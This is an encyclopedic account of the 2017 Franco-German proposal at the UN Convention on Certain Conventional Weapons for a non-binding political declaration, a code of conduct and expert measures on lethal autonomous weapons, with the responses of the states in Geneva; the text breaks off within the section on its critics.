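# The 2017 Franco-German Proposal for a Political Declaration on Autonomous Weapons

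## Background: the Geneva talks and the positions of France and Germany before November 2017

In November 2017 France and Germany submitted a joint working paper to a United Nations expert meeting in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). These weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention, though states have never agreed on an exact definition. The two governments proposed a non-binding political declaration and a code of conduct rather than a ban. The forum's rules and both governments' earlier statements there help explain this choice.

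### The convention and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention's main text contains general provisions, while separate protocols ban or restrict particular kinds of weapons. The parties can negotiate new protocols as concerns arise. By 2017 there were five, covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left after wars. A state must accept at least two protocols to become a party and is bound only by those it accepts.

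The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a proposal, however many governments support it. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on their annual meeting that November, the parties instructed their expert group on LAWS to work and to adopt its report by consensus. Even the meeting's agenda needed consensus, and when the chair's revised version failed to get it, the chair had to return to the version from three months earlier.

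In *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, an account of the talks by a French scholar who took part in them, Jeangène Vilmer (2016) reported that campaigners already suspected some governments of dragging the subject out in a forum where the consensus rule gave them control. He thought most of the reluctance came from a sincere belief that it was too early to decide about weapons nobody had built. But he also reported that Russia had warned it might walk out if the talks turned into negotiations on anything even somewhat binding, a warning that carried considerable weight under the consensus rule.

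States that lose patience with the talks can leave and write a treaty elsewhere, but the objectors stay out of it. When the CCW parties could not agree on a total ban on anti-personnel landmines, supporters of a ban concluded the Ottawa Treaty outside the convention in 1997.

Campaigners for a ban on LAWS preferred to cite Protocol IV as a case where the CCW had worked. The parties adopted it in October 1995, before armies had fielded the weapons it covers. It prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Lasers that blind as a side effect remain lawful, though users must take feasible precautions.

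The laser protocol is a good precedent for timing because it refutes the idea, which Jeangène Vilmer linked to a remark by Brazil, that states had only ever prohibited weapons already used for decades. It is less helpful for drafting, because a doctor can confirm permanent blindness, whereas autonomy, as Finland told the Geneva meetings, is a characteristic of a system and not a clearly defined weapon. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, so an outsider looking at the aircraft, or even at the wreckage it leaves, could not tell which had attacked.

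### From informal meetings to a formal group, 2013–2017

The subject reached the United Nations in May 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on it to the Human Rights Council. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations seeking a ban, later recalled that some two dozen countries welcomed the report but several called the subject a disarmament issue (Wareham, 2017, *Intervention at Germany’s informal event on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). It therefore moved to the CCW, on France's initiative. The French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who was chairing the convention's annual meeting, proposed a mandate for talks on 11 November 2013, and the parties adopted it four days later.

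Gandenberger (2013), in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*, described for the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will how states argued over that one sentence. India asked for a reference to the convention's purposes and got it. Cuba wanted to delete the words "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested adding "existing" technologies alongside the emerging ones, also without success. The final wording allowed states to "discuss" questions about emerging technologies in the area of LAWS, but not to negotiate. Human Rights Watch (2013) nevertheless told the meeting that the mandate could be the beginning of a process leading to a sixth protocol.

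Three informal meetings followed. Simon-Michel chaired the first, in May 2014, with 87 states present by Jeangène Vilmer's count. Germany's ambassador, Michael Biontino, chaired the next two, in April 2015 and April 2016, and attendance rose to 90 states and then 95. The topics stayed largely the same: definitions, human control, responsibility and legal review. In 2016, however, the parties allowed the meeting to agree on recommendations by consensus, according to UNODA (2016), the UN's disarmament office. The meeting used this power to recommend a formal expert group. Biontino's draft described the CCW as "the appropriate forum" for the subject, but Algeria, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others wanted "an appropriate forum" so that other bodies could also take it up.

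In December 2016 the convention's five-yearly Review Conference accepted the recommendation and created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties. It gave the group ten days of meetings in 2017 and named Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair. Under a footnote to the decision, the group would start in April if the convention's finances were in order by 1 March, and otherwise in August.

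The convention's finances were still not in order by August. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2017) reports that the convention's president postponed the April session and then cancelled it because governments had not paid their dues. Brazil owed most of the money and had paid nothing since 2010. It settled its debt later in the year, and the group met from 13 to 17 November 2017, with 86 countries attending. Nineteen months had passed since the last substantive talks, and half of the meeting time planned for 2017 had been lost.

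### What the delegations were arguing about

The debate in Geneva kept returning to a few rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to target combatants and military objectives, never civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians.

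Nobody disputed that these rules applied to LAWS, but governments disagreed about whether a machine could follow them. Kayser and Denk (2017) collected the views of European governments in *Keeping Control* for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that belongs to the campaign. Germany asked in 2014 whether a machine could ever weigh collateral damage against military advantage. Switzerland observed that many of the rules presume human value judgements. The Czech Republic thought that machines might one day apply the law better than soldiers do. Greece declined to predict either way, comparing the exercise to consulting the oracle of Delphi. The weapons did not yet exist in the form under discussion, so neither side could prove how they would perform.

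Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to review any new weapon it studies, develops, acquires or adopts, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and usually keeps the results confidential. Britain told the Geneva meetings that not all parties conduct formal reviews. Switzerland explained that autonomy makes reviews harder. Reviewers of an ordinary weapon can leave the judgement of proportionality to the person who fires it, but if the weapon is to make that judgement, they must also test how it does so, which would require new methods.

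Human control is the degree of human decision and supervision that a weapon must remain under. Almost every European government that spoke wanted some human control, and most called it "meaningful human control". France objected that "meaningful" was vague and, more seriously, that the phrase contradicted itself, because a weapon under meaningful control would not be fully autonomous. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2016 Biontino avoided the dispute by using "appropriate human involvement", a phrase no delegation had used before. The wording mattered because it would determine what a commitment covered. The Dutch government accepted control at the stage of planning and deployment, while Sweden wanted humans to keep making the targeting decisions themselves.

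### Three kinds of instrument, and what follows a breach

States can record an agreement on autonomous weapons in several forms. A legally binding instrument, either a treaty or a CCW protocol, creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. A state that breaches those obligations must stop and make reparation for the damage, and the other parties can bring a legal claim against it.

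The CCW has limited practical force because it has no inspectors or system of penalties. The parties consult one another and file national reports on their own compliance. In 2017 a growing number of reports described the use of incendiary weapons, the subject of Protocol III, against civilians. According to the United Nations' report, the annual meeting noted the concerns, condemned any such use without naming a country, and kept the item on its agenda.

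A political declaration is a joint statement of principles that commits governments politically but not legally. If a government goes back on it, other signatories can protest, publicise the breach or let relations suffer, but they have no legal claim.

A code of conduct contains more detailed rules of behaviour than a declaration. Some codes are binding, but the one that France and Germany had in mind was not, and breaking it would have had the same consequences as breaking a declaration. The detail would still make a breach easier to prove. If the code required a means of calling off an attack, for example, critics could prove that a government had fielded a system without one more easily than they could prove that it had neglected "human control" in general.

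A non-binding text can also repeat binding law. The Montreux Document of 2008, on private military and security companies, lists legal obligations that states already have and adds good practices. States can ignore the good practices without breaking the law, but the obligations still bind them even though the document itself does not. How much a declaration on LAWS would leave to goodwill therefore depends partly on how much one thinks IHL already requires, and France and Germany seemed to differ on that.

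### France: for talks, against a ban

France had started the CCW talks, and in 2013 it declared that humans must keep their role in the decision to open fire. It did not conclude that the weapons needed a ban. In papers for the April 2016 meeting, it defined LAWS very narrowly, as mobile systems with no human supervision and no link to the chain of command, probably able to learn. This definition excluded remotely operated, supervised and automatic weapons, and no existing weapon met it.

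France opposed a ban, first on legal grounds. It argued that a machine that selects and fires on a target does not necessarily violate IHL, and in certain circumstances might comply with it better than a human would. Commanders, in its view, would still exercise judgement in deciding where and when to activate the system. France therefore called a preventive prohibition "premature" and considered the weapons review the proper safeguard. It also did not want limits on research into autonomy for peaceful purposes.

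At the same time, France doubted that any army would want such a weapon, because a commander with no link to a system loses control of the operation and an unpredictable machine is militarily useless. This is a little hard to reconcile with France's opposition to a ban. The most likely explanation is that a treaty might define the weapons more broadly than France did. Jeangène Vilmer warned that a loose definition would include weapons already in service.

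His essay, written in his own name, also predicted and recommended an alternative, a non-binding "Geneva Document" modelled on the Montreux Document. He had first proposed the idea in a July 2014 paper for the French Policy Planning Staff. His draft code would have kept LAWS out of cities and restricted them to targets that are military by nature. It would have required that humans be able to cancel an attack and that the machine stop and consult its commander when something unforeseen happened. He conceded that a code would be "certainly insufficient", but he thought arms control for this technology illusory and wanted rules for managing a race that had already begun.

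### Germany: a ban in the end, a declaration first

Germany had promised more in November 2013, when the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats were about to form a government. Their draft coalition agreement said that Germany would work for the outlawing, under international law, of fully automated weapons that take the decision to use force away from humans. The defence blog Augen geradeaus! quoted the pledge in *Anlauf für Verbot ‚von ‚Killer-Robotern‘ in der UN-Waffenkonvention* (2013) on the day the CCW agreed to hold talks, and the final coalition agreement kept the sentence. The German word for "outlawing" in the pledge, *Ächtung*, can mean moral ostracism as well as prohibition, but the words "under international law" suggest that prohibition was meant.

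German diplomats kept to this language for some time. In 2015 they called autonomous decisions over life and death a "red line". They also went further than France on existing law, arguing that any honest weapons review would for the time being find LAWS illegal, given the state of artificial intelligence. Because countries conducted these reviews so differently, Germany suggested in 2016 that governments publish their procedures as a first step towards trust.

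In a letter of 19 June 2017, which Kayser and Denk quote, the German foreign ministry set out a timetable for the promise. It named a "political declaration or a code of conduct" as options for the short and medium term, and a "moratorium or prohibition" for the long term. France could sign a declaration or code of conduct without giving up its view that a ban was premature, while Germany could still call it a beginning. A declaration fell short of the coalition agreement because it would not outlaw the weapons.

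On 30 August 2017, the week after the cancelled session was due to take place, Biontino convened an informal event in Geneva to continue discussion of the subject. Speaking for the campaign, Wareham called the lack of progress on the unpaid dues unacceptable and urged governments to resume the talks. She also cited an open letter to the CCW from more than a hundred founders and directors of robotics and AI companies. The signatories implored the parties to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers" but did not specify how. Wareham argued that their letter should count as support for a 2015 letter that had demanded a ban. She said explicitly that the campaign wanted a new treaty banning fully autonomous weapons and would keep working until states had made one.

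## What the working paper proposed

France and Germany submitted their joint paper before the expert group opened its session on 13 November 2017. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.4, one of ten numbered working papers for the session, though some accounts call it a "non-paper", a diplomatic term for a text circulated without official standing.

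*Autonome Waffensysteme* (Grünwald and Kehl 2020), a study for the German parliament's office of technology assessment, gives the fullest account of the working paper's content. According to its page references, the two governments set out all four measures on the third and fourth pages of the working paper, which left little room for detail.

### The political declaration

States would have affirmed that humans will continue to make the final decision on the use of lethal force and will exercise sufficient control over lethal weapon systems. They would also have declared that international law, and international humanitarian law in particular, applies in full to the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons systems.

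The German federal government (Bundesregierung, 2018) described this declaration as the centre of the paper in its annual disarmament report. The government wanted all the CCW parties to join. This probably explains the mild wording, because a smaller group of like-minded states could have promised more, but a text for everyone had to suit Russia and the United States as well. Neither promise was new to the delegations. They already agreed that IHL applied, and Acheson (2017) reported from the session, in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, that every participating state also accepted that humans need some degree of control over weapons.

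Nobody would have checked whether governments kept their word. Each would have judged for itself whether its control was sufficient.

### The code of conduct

The code was to come next and set politically binding rules for developing and using LAWS. The Bundesregierung wrote more cautiously in its report that the parties "could" agree on a code in future. Neither its summary nor Grünwald and Kehl's mentions draft rules or a deadline. Jeangène Vilmer had already given examples of concrete rules, such as keeping LAWS out of cities, but France and Germany left the content to later talks.

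Germany had already tried this method for outer space. Almost any satellite has both civilian and military uses, so it is very hard to define a space weapon in a treaty. Germany therefore helped to start work on an international code of conduct for space, which the European Union then promoted. The code was meant to regulate what states do with their satellites, whatever the satellites are. The German government regarded it as an intermediate step towards legally binding arms control, much as its foreign ministry regarded a declaration on LAWS. Negotiations on the code failed in 2015, even though its rules would have been voluntary.

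### Transparency about weapons reviews

Grünwald and Kehl list three voluntary measures to build trust. Governments would identify and share good practice in the weapons reviews that Article 36 requires, allow observers at demonstrations of future LAWS, and exchange information with one another.

The idea about reviews was the oldest, since Germany had suggested in 2016 that governments publish their review procedures. AI for Humanity, the 2018 report that launched France's national AI strategy, also mentioned a French proposal for more transparency and confidence in how states review LAWS. Other governments would have learned from shared good practice who conducts a review, at what stage of development and with what tests, but not whether a particular weapon had passed.

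There was no settled good practice for weapons reviews. At the November session, Switzerland pointed out that an autonomous weapon may work within a network of older systems, such as sensors, which nobody has reviewed because nobody considered them weapons. Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, asked how a review could remain valid for a weapon that continues to learn afterwards. Exchanging methods might have helped with both problems, but no government had an established answer to share.

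These measures also lacked outside checks. Observers at a demonstration see one performance under conditions the host has chosen, and the host can change the software the next day. Grünwald and Kehl contrast such voluntary measures with the Vienna Document, a European agreement under which states disclose military information and accept some verification of it. They suggest that a worldwide version covering autonomous weapons would be effective, but France and Germany asked for much less.

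### The committee of technical experts

The fourth measure was a committee within the CCW that would regularly brief states on new technology relevant to LAWS, so that they could devise responses. It would have been advisory, with no power to inspect weapons or judge a government's conduct.

The diplomats needed technical advice, and a standing committee would have made it a regular part of the convention's work. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six outside specialists on the technology panel of 13 November, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sean Legassick of Google DeepMind. Such panels depended on whom the organisers invited that year. Germany had also initiated iPRAW, an international panel of researchers, to provide the talks with outside expertise.

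It was unclear how states would choose the committee's members, which troubled some delegations in Geneva. It was also unclear how the committee would be funded, in a year when the convention had cancelled a session over unpaid dues. The committee would also have had to learn about military software from the governments developing it, which had good reasons to keep it secret.

### "Sufficient control" and the gun turrets

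The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a German daily, described a case in which one soldier supervises several automatic gun turrets and has only seconds to decide. Such a situation would make the declaration's central promise hard to keep, and it is close to existing practice. According to Grünwald and Kehl, Israel has installed robotic sentry guns along the Gaza Strip, and South Korea may have done the same along its border with the North. These guns are reportedly equipped to operate fully automatically.

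If each turret holds its fire until the soldier presses a button, the soldier makes the ultimate decision, at least formally. But if four turrets each detect a target within the same eight seconds, the soldier has two seconds for each target, which is enough time to press the button but hardly enough to tell a fighter from a civilian.

If gun turrets fire unless a soldier stops them, the soldier has the last word in a sense, but the guns will shoot if the soldier does not intervene in time. The soldier might even switch the turrets on and walk away. A government could argue that a human had taken the ultimate decision by switching them on, and France's view that commanders exercise judgement when they activate a system was close to this argument. If "ultimate decision" covers both cases, only the word "sufficient" sets a limit.

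Sufficient control is difficult to define because it depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to comply with IHL, the promise largely repeats existing law, and the same arrangement might be lawful along an empty stretch of closed border but unlawful beside a village. If the purpose is to ensure that someone answers for mistakes, it seems unfair to blame a soldier who had two seconds to decide. Responsibility would more naturally fall on the commander who put one person in charge of four guns. If human dignity requires a person to consider each killing, two seconds is probably too short anywhere.

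The British organisation Article 36, named after the rule on weapons reviews, set out stricter conditions for "meaningful human control" in 2013. As Grünwald and Kehl summarise them, the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing the target and the likely effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action, and those responsible must be accountable for the result. The soldier with the button takes the positive action but lacks the required information. Under the Franco-German wording, a government could still assert that two seconds were sufficient.

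The vagueness was useful in the negotiations because "sufficient" avoided both "meaningful", to which France had objected, and the American term "appropriate". In 2018 the chair listed the four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns in circulation. The list, which Grünwald and Kehl reproduce, allows 192 combinations, from "ensuring sufficient human control" to "preserving substantive human participation".

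Germany also came to the session without its own definition of "human control". Sixteen months later, in March 2019, Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) were still urging the government in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* to define the term, perhaps in a defence ministry strategy paper. They worked at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, the Berlin institute that ran iPRAW.

### Which weapons the proposal covered

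At the November session, France repeated that LAWS were weapons with no human supervision once activated. Acheson reported that France, Germany and Russia also argued that a definition of fully autonomous weapons should include only future systems. By these criteria, the gun turrets were not LAWS, because a soldier supervised them and such turrets already existed.

The Harop, an Israeli drone meant mainly to destroy air defences, is a harder case. It succeeded the Harpy, which dates from the 1990s. Grünwald and Kehl explain that both drones search a defined area for radar signals on their own, locate the source, dive onto it and explode. Humans choose the area and launch the drone, but the drone finds the particular radar.

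A Harop used in this way fits the 2012 American definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It also fits the approach in *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, a paper from the Danish research institute DIIS that recommended looking at critical functions such as selecting the target and firing.

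Under the French understanding, the Harop was not a LAWS, most simply because it already existed. Without the restriction to future systems, its classification could change from one mission to the next, depending on the radio link. The drone is under supervision if operators watch the flight and can call off the attack, but it comes very close to what France described if they have no further contact after launch.

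Germany's later statements would have excluded the Harop for other reasons. In 2018 it limited its objection to weapons designed to harm people. The Harop attacks radars, although the explosion may well kill the crew beside them. Germany also treated the ability to learn as an essential part of autonomy. Grünwald and Kehl warn that a definition requiring the complete absence of humans would leave out a wide range of systems that operate with minimal supervision.

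France kept to its narrow scope in a later paper for the same group, *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), which again excluded remotely piloted and automated systems. The Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the French defence ministry, called lethal systems between these and LAWS "partially autonomous". Its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* rejected LAWS but accepted partially autonomous systems, provided that humans remain in command.

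It is less clear that the declaration was meant to be so narrow. In Grünwald and Kehl's account, states would promise sufficient control over lethal weapon systems in general, which would include the Harop and the turrets. In the Bundesregierung's summary, the promise concerns LAWS alone. On the French understanding of LAWS, that version is close to a contradiction, because states would promise to control weapons that by definition nobody supervises. A press report, stol.it's *Killerroboter auf Vormarsch*, described the code of conduct as covering all present and future weapon systems. The broad reading makes better sense, because the promise would then have something to apply to.

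Under the plan to invite observers to demonstrations of future LAWS, a government that demonstrated a weapon with no human supervision would apparently be showing them a breach of the declaration, unless switching the weapon on counted as the ultimate decision. France did not entirely rule out such weapons. On 15 November it told the session that it could not consider deploying them until they were proven able to comply with IHL. It also said that humans must keep the ability to make the final decision on lethal force.

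### Why the two governments did not propose a ban

Both governments told the session that a ban was premature. According to Grünwald and Kehl, they reasoned that LAWS did not yet exist and that states did not fully understand the systems they would be regulating. The German government also argued that the CCW parties were too divided to achieve a ban at the time.

The technical committee would have helped to supply knowledge that might have removed the uncertainty, but that knowledge would not necessarily have changed the minds of governments that wanted to keep their options open. Germany still wanted to outlaw the weapons eventually, so waiting was mainly a tactic. France had legal objections to a ban, which better information about the technology might have confirmed.

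Both governments wanted to take some action without delay. Germany and other delegations told the session that they could not wait to resolve every complexity before acting. The German government wrote that action was already necessary to keep research and development worldwide within international law.

States that know too little to ban a weapon may still know enough to make promises about it. A ban has to separate forbidden weapons from permitted ones, whereas governments can promise to keep humans in charge without first agreeing on what a LAWS is. This was attractive in a forum where definitions had repeatedly caused deadlock. According to Davis and Verbruggen's chapter *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the chair, Ambassador Gill, tried to steer the November session away from definitions. Even so, DIIS found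 that disagreement over the meaning of autonomy complicated the discussions and took up most of the time.

The declaration would only have postponed that dispute. Anyone drafting a code of conduct for LAWS would have had to decide which weapons it covered, and the parties already disagreed about whether to include systems in service, such as the Harop.

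## How governments responded in Geneva

Governments discussed the Franco-German paper on three of the session's five days. Several mentioned it in the opening debate on 13 November, France and Germany defended it on the 15th, and on the 16th delegations argued about what to do next. Ray Acheson summarised each day's debate for Reaching Critical Will, part of one of the ban campaign's founding organisations. Acheson clearly wanted a ban, but the summaries record in some detail what each delegation said.

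### Support for a declaration

Belgium, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland spoke in favour of a political declaration on 16 November, according to *In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson, 2017). All seven are European, and they differed on the declaration's content and purpose. Wareham lists 35 countries that spoke in that debate, and the list does not include France or Germany.

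Switzerland made the fullest case for a declaration, which on the 15th it had called a pragmatic and achievable next step that could give the talks momentum. It wanted the text to describe the characteristics of autonomous weapons and to commit states to a certain level of human control, which would have been more specific than "sufficient control". Switzerland also thought that the CCW had to show it could move from discussion to practical measures if it was to remain the right forum, and that such measures would not rule out further regulation.

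Belgium and Spain suggested that a declaration could lead to a draft code of conduct. Spain had said in the opening debate that the code might contain a register of transparency measures. This was a modest proposal from a government that considered autonomous weapons contrary to *jus cogens*, the fundamental rules of international law from which no state may depart. But Spain also wanted to exclude armed drones and the automated defences of ships and aircraft from the definition, so its legal objection applied to a fairly small class of weapons.

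The Netherlands and Brazil both used the phrase "meaningful human control", but they meant different requirements by it. The Netherlands saw no need for a ban as long as humans kept meaningful control in the "wider loop", meaning the whole process of planning and deploying a weapon. Brazil replied that the wider loop might help to establish who was responsible for an attack, but not which weapons could comply with IHL. It argued that establishing compliance required humans to control the "inner loop".

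Poland and Latvia also supported the technical committee and wanted it to report to the expert group. Latvia is hard to classify, because Acheson also lists it among the governments that did not yet want any tangible outcome. Latvia warned against acting before states knew what they were acting on, and said that ambiguity about definitions gives "imaginary satisfaction" but then causes states problems for decades. That is close to an objection to the Franco-German method of making promises first and settling the definition later.

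Japan's position was similar. It called the paper "persuasive and valuable" on the 15th, but said the next day that states needed more discussion to build common understandings. It had little reason to hurry because it agreed with the United States that weapons without human interaction were unattractive, since commanders must obey the law and avoid hitting their own troops.

### What the European Union said

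Campaigners also counted the European Union as a supporter. In *Confronting reality*, Acheson (2017) reported that on the opening day the EU had indicated preliminary support for a declaration, and Wareham later wrote that the EU had supported the Franco-German proposal.

The European Union's *EU Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2017) does not support this. The EU's speaker said that the group's work could lead to best practices and policy guidelines, and noted that France and Germany had "tabled proposals in this regard". The speaker also expressed general support for ideas that would help states keep up with technology and follow up their discussions. That description fits the technical committee reasonably well, but the statement does not mention a political declaration or a code of conduct.

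The EU spoke for all its members, which in 2017 included Britain. According to Wareham, Britain strongly opposed even discussing politically binding measures, which probably explains why the EU went no further. Although the EU did not endorse the declaration, it supported much of what the declaration would have contained. It expected all parties to reaffirm that international law fully applies to LAWS and that "appropriate human controls" are in place.

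### Ban supporters who would accept an interim step

By the end of the session, 22 states were calling for a ban. Wareham lists them as Algeria, Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, Guatemala, the Holy See, Iraq, Mexico, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Palestine, Panama, Peru, Uganda, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Pakistan had been the first, in May 2013. Brazil and Iraq joined on the opening day of the November session, and Uganda joined later that week. Thirteen of the 22 were Latin American, and none belonged to the EU. Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe were not yet parties to the convention, and at the annual meeting a week later the United Nations recorded Egypt as a signatory and the other two as observers.

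Argentina, Brazil and Chile were willing to consider a declaration on the way to a treaty, but each attached conditions.

Argentina could support a gradual approach if the declaration was meant as the starting point for a legally binding instrument. It also suggested comparing how countries review new weapons and drawing up a list of minimum common elements, on which states could base a future treaty. France and Germany wanted a similar exchange only to build trust.

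Brazil did not entirely reject a declaration if it could help states reach a definition and commit to the view that international humanitarian law applies. The Franco-German text already met the second condition but left the definition for later.

Chile set the strictest terms. It wanted a solid text that reflected most states' will to do more and committed them to a preventive moratorium. The joint paper did not propose a moratorium. Adding one would have won over Chile but made the text even less acceptable to Russia and the United States.

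Pakistan likewise said in the opening debate that voluntary measures could only be an interim step towards a binding mechanism. For these governments, the value of a declaration depended on whether a treaty followed, and France had not agreed that one should.

### The Non-Aligned Movement and the objectors

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, took a new position at the session when Venezuela, speaking on its behalf, called for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The movement wanted the expert group to work out the instrument's elements in 2018, and a moratorium until states had concluded it. It said that a political declaration or other voluntary measures could not substitute for binding law. This position still allowed a member such as Chile to accept a declaration as a temporary measure.

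The movement asked for prohibitions or restrictions but did not specifically call for a ban, so not all its members should be counted among the 22. Wareham took its statement to mean that most states now saw a need for new international law. That reading may overstate their support, because states can join a group statement despite considerable reluctance. India, a member, warned on the opening day against regulation based on an incomplete understanding of the technology.

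Some governments objected to the proposal more directly. On the 15th, as Acheson reported, Algeria said that it could not envisage voluntary measures without a binding instrument. It wanted a protocol prohibiting the weapons first and other mechanisms afterwards. Panama considered a declaration or code of conduct insufficient and thought it might create gaps. Zambia had reservations about the substance of the declaration and did not want to join a process that might never conclude. It preferred a binding instrument that would regulate or ban the weapons, citing earlier bans on other weapons. Uganda predicted that any attempt to avoid a prohibition or moratorium would lead to the weapons being built and tested, and asked where the testing was most likely to happen.

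Cuba had concerns about the declaration and the code, and asked for the group's report to note the lack of consensus on them. It also objected to a committee of experts with limited membership, and Brazil shared this concern. With a small committee, most governments would have had to rely on advice from specialists whom others might have chosen. The Non-Aligned Movement similarly insisted that discussions always take place in an open and inclusive forum.

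### The United States, Russia and China

The United States said that it did not support a declaration "at this time", and it considered a ban premature. Its working paper for the session, *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), proposed identifying characteristics of LAWS instead of negotiating a definition. The delegation argued that no fixed minimum level of human control suits every weapon. It therefore had reason to be wary of a common promise of "sufficient control", which might become a single standard.

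The Americans also said that uncontrollable weapons were not a realistic issue for the CCW, and that states would not develop weapons they could not control. This is not obviously a reason to oppose a declaration, since a government loses little by promising not to do something it does not want to do. Chile made the same point about a ban, saying that states should not mind prohibiting weapons that do not exist. The more substantial American reason was probably that the United States expected autonomy to bring military and humanitarian benefits, including less collateral damage.

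Russia rejected any concrete output, even an interim one, and specifically opposed a political declaration. It told the session that these were still early days and that progress should come in "little steps". In its working paper, quoted in Defense One (2017), Russia called the "lack of working samples" of such weapons the main problem in the discussion. France and Germany also held that LAWS did not yet exist, but saw this as a reason to act early. The outside experts who spoke on 13 November disputed Russia's premise, saying that crude autonomous weapons could already be deployed and that only weapons able to comply with the law were a long way off.

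Israel thought it was too early even to define the weapons. Wareham lists Israel, Britain, Russia and the United States among the strong opponents of politically binding measures. South Korea wanted a "more secure grasp" of the subject before considering outcomes. Britain said it was too early for a ban because states had not defined the weapons. Acheson called this a catch-22, since other governments were refusing to work on a definition.

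China said on 16 November that it supported neither a political declaration nor a code of conduct. It complained that some delegations were talking about unicorns while others talked about zebras and donkeys, and it wanted the CCW to concentrate on a working definition.

Sources differ on whether China then supported a ban. Acheson listed it on the 15th among the states reiterating their support for one, and so did Evans (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings*. But China is not on Wareham's list of 22 or the list in Davis and Verbruggen. Only two of these four accounts are independent, because Evans drew on Acheson's summaries, and Davis and Verbruggen relied on the campaign's list. The omission is the better evidence, since the campaign would have wanted to claim the support of a major military power if it could. China had told the session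 that autonomous weapons unable to meet the requirements of IHL should be prohibited. A sympathetic listener could easily have taken this conditional position for support for a ban on the whole class.

### What reached the group's report

Ambassador Gill presented a draft report on the afternoon of 16 November. Brazil complained that the conclusions left out both the proposed political declaration and the majority's support for a legally binding instrument. France, Italy and Egypt asked for wording that welcomed the submitted proposals more actively. Gill replied that he did not want to refer to specific documents. Naming the Franco-German paper would presumably have meant also naming the Non-Aligned Movement's paper and recording who objected to each.

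Switzerland suggested language on continuing to discuss "possible pathways" for addressing the challenges of LAWS, and five other delegations supported it. Egypt asked to replace "pathways" with "options", the word in the group's mandate. In the final text, the group listed "possible options" among its subjects for 2018, "without prejudging policy outcomes and taking into account past, present and future proposals". This reference to proposals included the declaration but did not name it.

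China wanted to delete the paragraph on IHL because it saw no consensus on the wording. Switzerland answered that deleting it would raise doubts about whether the law covered some weapons, eight other delegations agreed that the paragraph was crucial, and it was kept. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*, the group affirmed that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including the potential development and use of LAWS. The parties had therefore adopted one of the Franco-German declaration's two principles by consensus, though it was the one that nobody had seriously disputed.

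The other principle, human control over lethal force, became a subject for further study under the heading of "human-machine interaction". Brazil disliked the phrase "human involvement" in the draft because it seemed to prejudge the choice of a term. Gill explained that he had chosen it to avoid all the terms in dispute. France asked to cut two sentences from the passage on human-machine interaction, or to move them into the chair's summary, because it found them too detailed and premature, but Austria, Brazil and Ireland objected.

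The group adopted its report at about seven in the evening on 17 November. Most states complained that it lacked ambition. Gill said that from a national perspective he shared their disappointment, but they could discuss policy directions the following year.

*Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (Teicher, 2017), an account for the ICT4Peace Foundation, which took part in the session, reported that a "critical mass" of states had been ready for a political declaration. It blamed the failure on the view of the United States, Russia and others that it was too early to negotiate one in a forum that works by consensus. Their opposition was enough to prevent a declaration, but "critical mass" overstates the support for it, and Brazil had used the same phrase about a treaty. Besides the two sponsors, only seven governments had clearly backed a declaration, and one of them, Latvia, was in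 no hurry. Even if the United States and Russia had relented, France and Germany would still have had to persuade China, Algeria and Cuba.

On 24 November the convention's annual meeting accepted the group's recommendation and gave the group ten more days in 2018, in sessions on 9–13 April and 27–31 August, with Gill again in the chair. None of the 21 states that spoke on the subject opposed this. The campaign had asked for at least four weeks. The parties left the mandate unchanged, so the group could still "explore and agree on possible recommendations", including a declaration, if no party objected.

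## The charge that the proposal was too weak, and what later events show

The United States and Russia thought the Franco-German proposal came too early, while campaigners, German opposition parties and some scholars thought it asked for too little. The critics who found it too weak made four complaints, and later events support some better than others.

### Voluntary rules and the military powers

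The most obvious complaint was that a voluntary promise would not restrain the states most likely to build the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2019), in *‘Killer Robots:’ Ban Treaty Is the Only Credible Solution*, argued that only new international law could deal with the problems these weapons raise. In the German parliament, the Greens and the Left wanted a binding ban, which willing states would conclude outside the CCW if necessary. Lorenz Rubner explained the reasoning in *Diplomats vs. Robots* (2020), a post on the German international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. Critics of "soft law", meaning rules without legal force, expect governments to ignore it, but they expect a treaty to eventually draw in hesitant states.

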